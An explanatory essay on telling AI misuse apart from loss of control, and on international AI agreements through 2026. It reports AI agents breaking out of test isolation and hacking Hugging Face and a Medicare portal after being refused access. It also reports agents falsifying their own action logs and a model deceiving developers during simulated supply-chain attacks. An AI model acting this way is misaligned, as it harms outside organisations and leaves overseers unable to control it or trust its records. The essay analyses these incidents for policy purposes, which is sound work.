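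*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned posts within seconds. Its review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. The government is developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages because commercial models handle them too poorly for surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the study, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese procurement documents, company filings and the job advertisements.

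A state can do all this without breaking its own laws, because it writes them. Chinese regulations require AI providers to detect, restrict or remove content that "subverts state power" or "harms the national image". According to Ryan and colleagues, a national standard issued in 2025 also requires providers to exclude any source of training data that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable". A company that refuses to help silence a dissident may therefore be breaking the law.

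Xinjiang's 2017 regulation on extremism lists "irregular" beards and refusing radio and television as signs of extremism. The Chinese government describes its policy in the region as lawful action against terrorism, after attacks that killed many people. But a rule that treats ordinary religious practice as a warning of violence gives the people it targets little protection, even if officials always followed it.

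A similar question arises in democracies. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department designated Anthropic a security and supply-chain risk, the company sued, and in August a judge ruled in its favour. The dispute suggests that Anthropic didn't trust existing law to prevent mass surveillance, though it isn't evidence that the department planned any.

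The courts have not settled what the law allows. In an earlier ruling, the judge declined to decide which uses are lawful, and the Cato Institute (2026) argues that Congress should decide. An international rule against "unlawful" surveillance would let each government set its own limits, so a useful rule would have to name the practices it forbids.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

AI-assisted fraud and sexual deepfakes are common, and each case usually harms one person or a few. An AI-assisted epidemic could kill millions, but its probability is so uncertain that calculating expected deaths can't settle which of these threats deserves more attention.

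Some critics argue that concern about catastrophe takes money, staff and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI is already hurting. Attention to distant dangers may also suit developers better than complaints about products they sell today. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that the technology industry's idea of "AI safety" leaves out protection from governments, even though the Chinese authorities are already using AI for repression. Progress on present harms is also easier to measure, since a bank that introduces a new check can find out within months whether fraud has fallen.

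The usual reply is that society can learn from frequent harms as they happen, whereas the first engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Precautions against it have to come early, when there are no past victims to demand them. Work on frequent harms and work on catastrophic ones also compete less than they seem to. A virologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge would probably not otherwise be investigating romance scams, and account monitoring can catch both scammers and people planning a poisoning.

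This reply is fairly convincing about specialists but less so about legislation, because a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year. Critics would have the strongest case for crowding out if they could point to a budget or bill that dropped protection against fraud or sexual deepfakes to make room for measures against catastrophic risks.

State repression is hard to place on either side of this argument because it happens every day but can also deprive a million people of their liberty and continue for years. A policy that ranked dangers by the number of people killed in a single event could leave it out entirely.

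## How misuse differs from loss of control

A fraudster or a spy who uses an AI system wants at least some of the harm that follows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to, and to the victims it looked much like a crime. Three questions help to tell the two kinds of event apart:

1. Did a person intend the harm?
2. Did the system do what its operator asked? (The operator is whoever runs the system and sets its task.)
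3. Could the operator stop it?

In plain misuse, all three answers are yes. The people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign chose the targets, Claude did most of what they asked, and the attack couldn't continue without their approval. In plain loss of control, all three answers are no. Other combinations are possible. If a clerk tells an agent to delete some old files, forgetting that one is the only copy of a contract, the answers are no, yes and yes. A more obedient system wouldn't have prevented this ordinary mistake.

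The second question is harder than it looks because instructions always leave things out. Someone who asks an agent to book a cheap flight doesn't usually think to forbid it from using a stolen credit card. "What the operator asked" should therefore include limits that the operator would obviously have set if the matter had come up. The answer to the third question depends on when the operator learns of the harm. Being able to switch a system off in a second doesn't help an operator prevent harm that he hears about a month later.

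### Other ways of dividing the risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, a term they reserve for situations with no clear path to regaining control. The break-ins of 2026 don't meet that definition, since the developer could still shut its agents down, but they do meet a looser one that requires only that nobody could readily stop the agents at the time. The looser definition seems more useful for rules on reporting and prevention, which have to apply before a situation becomes irreversible.

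Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against those wishes, while in a mistake it causes harm without realising. To tell misalignment from a mistake, an investigator has to judge what the system "knew". The best available evidence is usually the reasoning that an agent writes out before acting, which outsiders seldom see. Like Boulanin and colleagues' definition, the paper's definition of misuse also leaves out governments that use their own repressive systems as designed. The three questions avoid both problems, but they don't explain why a system went beyond its instructions, which an engineer needs to know to repair it.

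Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that accidents and misuse don't cover every risk from AI. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's careless mistake or a user's malicious act, and away from the pressures that made that step likely. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its engineers had turned off the emergency braking during tests, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe link to a fear that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. AI can also create danger without any accident or misuse. If it made hidden nuclear missiles easier to find, governments might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

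Their argument is a good reason to add a fourth question, about why the operator ran the system that way, but the first three are still useful.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face.

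Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

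The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

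The answer to the first question is therefore no. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The answer to the second is also no, although OpenAI had asked the agents to break into something. One agent described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then continued. Other agents refused to take part.

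Third, OpenAI could stop the agents only after it noticed them. The main intrusion began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert didn't come until 19 July. The attack had been winding down for a week by then, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. If falsification became common, an operator able to shut agents down might have no reliable way of knowing when to do it.

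OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do. It later found that using the same software and instructions as ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, said the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance" and pointed to OpenAI's possible stock-market listing. That may be right, but OpenAI's account of reduced safeguards and warnings that didn't reach the right managers doesn't show that commercial pressure was the cause.

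OpenAI also had some influence over the independent investigation. It set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### The Medicare portal and the simulated attack

In the second case, an internal OpenAI agent had a much more innocent task, researching public spending on medicine. On 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it access to some information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file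 names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

This is a clearer example of a system exceeding its instructions than the Hugging Face break-in, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. It also shows that an off switch can be of little use when a developer discovers an incident only afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI found it by searching through billions of past runs.

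The third case took place in a simulation. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on and install themselves. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the targets lay outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also used fake identities to deceive software developers and to argue against accurate security reviews.

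It is less certain here that the model disobeyed. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then explicitly restricted the task to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Vague instructions may therefore explain part of the 29.2%, but not all of it.

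The percentage also doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

| Event | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system do as asked? | Could the operator stop it? |
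|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | No | Only after noticing, eight days later |
| Medicare portal | No | No | Not in time |
| Simulated supply-chain attack | No | No, though one reply was vague | Yes |
| Zero Energy | No | Yes | Yes |

The table includes Zero Energy, the practice network that GPT-6 Astra took over in AISI's other test, for comparison. Help Net Security reports that AISI gave the models an objective in that test and let them choose the method, so Astra was doing what it had been asked to do. The Zero Energy test is better evidence of what a criminal could do with the model, while the simulated supply-chain attack is better evidence of what the model might do to a well-meaning customer.

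### Cases that are partly both

Suppose an extortionist releases an autonomous agent, tells it to attack as many companies as it can, and deliberately keeps no means of recalling it. He intends the harm and the agent does as he asked, so this is misuse even though he can't stop it. If the agent then attacks a hospital he had told it to spare, it is also out of his control. He is morally responsible for both attacks, since he chose to release something he couldn't recall. But arresting him won't stop the agent, so someone else has to be able to, such as the company whose computers it runs on.

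Running a stolen model is misuse as long as the model does what the thief wants, because the thief controls that copy even though the developer no longer can. The developer would be in nearly the same position if a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, but then the model would have taken the weights itself. Theft can also lead to loss of control. A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the developer's monitoring or the surrounding software that made OpenAI's agents much less likely to attack infrastructure, so he may have more trouble controlling the model than its developer did.

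A reckless operator knowingly takes an unreasonable risk of harm without wanting the harm to happen. The closest real example may be OpenAI, which missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the affected service and resumed the cybersecurity tests.

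OpenAI says the managers who handled the July incident didn't understand what the agents had been doing. That sounds more like negligence than recklessness, because a reckless person knows about the risk. The distinction could matter in court, since offences of unauthorised access often require intent or knowledge. An Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime in the Medicare case, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

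Public bodies can take similar risks. The programmer Simon Willison discusses evaluations in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. The agents began attacking real targets, which he found "entirely unsurprising". The agents hadn't escaped from anything, so the failure was mostly in how AISI had set up the test.

### Which remedies work against which danger

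Misuse and loss of control have different causes, so a measure that works well against one may do little about the other. In the table below, "alignment research" means work on getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend.

| Remedy | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Connect harmful requests to a person | Little use when the developer's own agents cause the harm |
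| Refusal training | Blocks many harmful requests | Limited use when nobody makes a harmful request |
| Criminal law | Deters and punishes offenders | Can punish a reckless operator but can't deter a model |
| Alignment research | Little use if the operator wants the harm | Makes systems more likely to stay within their task |
| Means of shutting a system down | Work if someone other than the offender has them | Stop the activity once someone notices it |
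| Independent evaluation | Measures dangerous abilities | Measures how often a model exceeds its instructions |
| Secure weights | Keep thieves out | Make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Incident reports | Warn others about offenders' methods | Warn others about failures |

Misuse and loss of control are not entirely separate. Some of the agents that came across the attack on Hugging Face wrote that it was unethical and left, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it less likely to join in harm that nobody requested. OpenAI applies safeguards against both problems to Astra, and "Path to Astra" treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, each requiring safeguards.

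The last three remedies in the table are attractive starting points for an agreement between governments because they don't require governments to agree first on which danger is worse. They must still be thorough enough to cover both. Testing only whether a model can break into a network won't show whether it does so uninvited. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

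Some remedies for misuse make loss of control more likely, and vice versa. A model that obeyed its user perfectly would never exceed its instructions, but it would help any poisoner who asked. A model that followed its own judgement about right and wrong would refuse the poisoner, but it would be harder for everyone else to control. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Most people would probably approve of that aim, but nobody had authorised the agents to destroy anything.

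Testing creates a more immediate conflict. To find out how much a model could help a criminal, evaluators have to see what it can do without its safeguards. But a capable model without safeguards is also more likely to get out of control, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI. Evaluators should presumably keep testing, since otherwise nobody would know how dangerous the model was, but they should isolate such tests much more carefully and keep monitoring on even when the filters are off. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its more capable models, and for the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

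Filters against misuse can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands, so the company turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI later gave it access to models without those restrictions, but a victim needs such access on the first day of an attack.

### What the victim sees

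The company or government under attack can see what an intruder does on its computers, but not what instructions the intruder received. Stolen passwords and copied files look the same whether a spy agency ordered the theft or an agent was trying to pass a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and learned who was behind it only when OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

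For a company, this is mostly a problem of whom to blame. Between rival states it could be much more dangerous, because a government that believes it is under attack may retaliate. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that Washington or Beijing could easily assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a government that had ordered an intrusion could use the channel to lie about it.

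A denial alone is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's intrusion was an accident. An innocent rival would always say it was an accident, and a guilty one would say so nine times out of ten. Hearing the claim therefore raises the probability only to about 22%. If the rival also hands over records that a guilty government could convincingly forge only one time in ten, the probability rises to about 74%. But those records might reveal secrets about the rival's best models, and the agents at OpenAI had already tampered with some of their own records.

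An honest answer can also be wrong. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. If someone had asked the company on 12 July whether the attack came from OpenAI, it would presumably have said no and believed it. A government that relied on such an answer from a domestic company could give a rival a false assurance and later appear to have lied.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, according to VOA, the American broadcaster. The distinction is sensible for deciding how to respond, but a victim usually can't tell in the first hours which has happened. It would be safer to report a serious intrusion based on its effects and work out the cause afterwards. In the same VOA report, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy,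 suggests one such trigger for reporting, which is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

### Whether the real problem is control over companies

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the term "loss of control" misplaces the blame. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says that society is losing control over the companies that make the technology, not over the technology, according to the Swiss news site cash.ch. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, so he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for chief executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. Spielkamp's *Künstliche Intelligenz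 ist kein Naturereignis* (2026), whose title means "artificial intelligence is not a natural event", also warns politicians and journalists against repeating the companies' own alarms.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously but complain that extreme optimism and pessimism both distract people from asking who is responsible.

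The evidence from 2026 supports much of the objection. OpenAI had monitoring that could probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but hadn't turned it on for these tests. Its staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier. After recording the Medicare incident internally, the company took almost a month to tell Australia. A regulator could have required better on all three points without any advance in alignment research.

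Stronger control over companies still wouldn't be enough. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents, but they got out through flaws nobody knew about, which could also happen to a careful company. AISI has no shareholders, but agents in its tests attacked real targets too. In its simulation, clearer instructions didn't entirely stop Astra. A chief executive who feared prison might decide not to run such a model, which would be an important gain, but that wouldn't help anyone make the model reliable.

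Severe penalties could also discourage companies from admitting what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues say that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future affected some decisions about how they wrote their report, though they stand by its conclusions. If embarrassment might discourage developers, the threat of prison would probably discourage them more. A law could reduce the problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Otherwise some incidents may never come to light. The agency that runs Medicare learned about its own break-in from an email that OpenAI chose to send.

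## What existing international agreements say about misuse

No international AI agreement required OpenAI to tell Australia about the break-in. Governments and companies have issued declarations, pledges and appeals on AI safety since 2023, but the only treaty described here is a Council of Europe convention. Useful points of comparison are who has joined each agreement, what it covers on misuse, whether it is binding and who checks compliance.

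### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. They named deliberate misuse and problems of control as sources of serious risk, and were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* notes that this was the first time such a coalition had acknowledged particular risks from frontier AI. The summit also launched the process behind the International AI Safety Report. But the signatories promised little more than to develop their own policies and continue discussions, and they did not assign anyone to monitor compliance.

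Later that month, cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States, published guidelines for developing AI systems that are "secure by design", meaning that protection is built in from the start instead of added after an attack. For example, the guidelines advise developers to guard their models' weights and watch for tampering with training data. The guidelines are advisory and address misuse only indirectly, since protecting a model makes it harder to steal but doesn't stop a customer from asking it to write ransomware.

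In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. These promises go further than anything governments had promised at Bletchley. Their weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Public evidence of compliance also comes largely from the companies. OpenAI, for instance, reported in early 2025 that it had published safety reports on five models since Seoul.

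The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on safety. Fifty-eight countries signed its statement, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only non-military uses of AI, as the earlier summits' texts did.

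The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had wider support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing it by the end of the summit. It is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, relies on voluntary cooperation and covers misuse only in general terms. The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration gives no foreign body power over American companies. A declaration that requires less of its signatories can attract more of them, so the number of signatories is poor evidence that governments agree on rules.

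### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The first ten signatories included the European Union and two states outside the Council, the United States and Israel. Signing shows an intention to join, but only ratification binds a state. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

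The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the agreement that deals most directly with misuse by governments. States that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. They must also protect privacy and democratic processes, assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in another way.

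The convention's exemptions weaken it considerably. National defence is outside its scope. A state also doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. A security service that used AI to track dissidents would probably claim this exemption. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt as well, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The research exemption would cover much of what a developer does before releasing a dangerous model.

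States that join the convention report to a conference of all the parties and must set up oversight at home. The convention doesn't provide for inspectors or fines, or list forbidden uses. It also does little about private criminals, since it doesn't require states to make AI-assisted fraud or hacking an offence.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal to companies, governments and the United Nations. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. These first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain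 or France. More leaders had joined by November.

The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
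- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The text hardly mentions misuse. Its examples of recent danger are AI systems that got around safeguards and broke into real computers, which is closer to loss of control. Only one sentence, a general requirement to develop and use AI in line with international law, clearly covers a government that uses AI to repress people. The proposed measures, especially independent evaluation, would still help against misuse.

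The appeal is not binding. It creates no agency or compulsory testing regime, and it doesn't specify the thresholds that would bring states together (Hindustan Times, 2026). Its demand for "mandatory" tests is addressed to companies, but a company can't require tests of its competitors' models. Governments would have to legislate, and the signatories didn't promise to.

### The United States and China

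Four days later, after several years of intermittent contact, the two countries where developers build nearly all the leading models reached their own agreement. The American think tank CFR reported in May 2026 that they were considering resuming an AI safety dialogue that began under President Biden.

The White House published the result of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the two relevant promises. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same two steps. The main difference was one of vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and said Xi seemed to like the term, while the ministry said only that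 it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The published wording doesn't mention misuse or define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. If a Chinese criminal used an American model to shut down a hospital, for example, the two governments might disagree about whether that was an AI incident or an ordinary crime.

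Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about something it hasn't heard of. The two governments would then need a shared threshold for passing reports on, and technical staff to do it.

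Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up its technology to a competitor it was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States and China also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum may matter as much for AI as the channel does if the first sign of an incident is a military network going down.

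### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Pacific economies and met Xi the next day for about an hour and then an impromptu lunch. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

The main result announced afterwards concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second rule is narrower than the first. It would allow a drone to pick out and destroy a single truck without human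 involvement, which the first rule forbids, because few people would call that a major operation.

No agreed text settles which he meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, which is more general, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

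In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that principle to conventional forces. This would be an advance on paper, but compliance would be harder to check because there are far more conventional weapons and many already use some automation.

The meeting produced less on civilian AI. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the talks, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents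 expected to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the agreement with China, Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and that Trump would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement.

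The accord is a national pledge, not an international agreement, but it covers companies whose models people use worldwide. It includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call in November. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

An external auditor could help, depending on what it is allowed to see and who chooses it. In finance, an auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that apply to every company. Without such rules, an auditor of AI companies might only be able to confirm that a company followed its own policy. That would be useful, but it would not show whether the policy was strict enough.

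### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

Six states signed it that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report, also lists four civil society groups. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI organisations had signed, according to dpa-AFX. The number of states may be slightly lower than 18, because a country with both a president and a prime minister could count twice.

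The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did Bessent for the United States, but none of these countries was among the six on the first list. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the United Arab Emirates, reports that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union.

The Paris Call contains more about misuse than the other 2026 texts. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, describes the call's three groups of commitments in detail.

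The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluators would pay particular attention to malicious use in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare models from different companies without relying on each company's choice of tests.

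The second group concerns warnings. The signatories promise to strengthen early alerts and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan to provide confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation. Such channels might have helped at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

The third covers responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, give access to qualified independent experts, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to shut a model down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Hugging Face and Mistral signed even though they distribute open-weight models, which no developer can shut down once others have copies.

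None of this is legally binding. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French announcement contains no timetable or sanctions. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming result from the same test and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promises.

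### The United Nations and the Bridgetown call

The UN has two bodies working on AI, neither of which can make rules. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence, including the figures on computing power given earlier. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, governments discuss what to do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung.

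Guterres tried to go further at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which ended on 23 November. He and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, called on UN members to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and states would report serious incidents across borders. Guterres wants compatible national systems rather than a single global one.

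The call is a political appeal by the summit's hosts, so it doesn't bind the countries that attended. It is unclear who will formally support it, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A year is also very short for a negotiation among nearly 200 states. But if Guterres only needs compatible national approaches, the states could start with a few common definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident, and leave each country to write its own law. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

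### What governments want

The Trump administration holds that international rules would slow the United States down while it is winning. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and believes such rules could destroy the technology's potential, although he also says it has "some bad elements" that need watching. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. This position explains why the administration accepts a hotline and a voluntary accord but not an institution. Under it, the United States can also take part in the Paris meeting without signing the result.

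A lead in AI can make talks easier as well as harder. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. Chan still thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought in the autumn that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

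China has been more willing to sign general texts. It joined the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. It says it supports human control and a larger role for developing countries. But it was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Its reasons are unclear, but may partly be that independent evaluators would need access to Chinese models while the United States is restricting China's access to chips. China objects to those restrictions and could reasonably suspect that limits on the most advanced AI would preserve the United States' lead.

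The Europeans and most of the other signatories argue mainly that they are exposed to risks from models developed elsewhere. In the Paris Call they state that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. These governments have so few leading developers of their own that they can't do much about frontier models by regulating their own industries, although the European Union has binding rules for companies that sell there. Macron wants to use market access more widely, and argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that it should be conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call.

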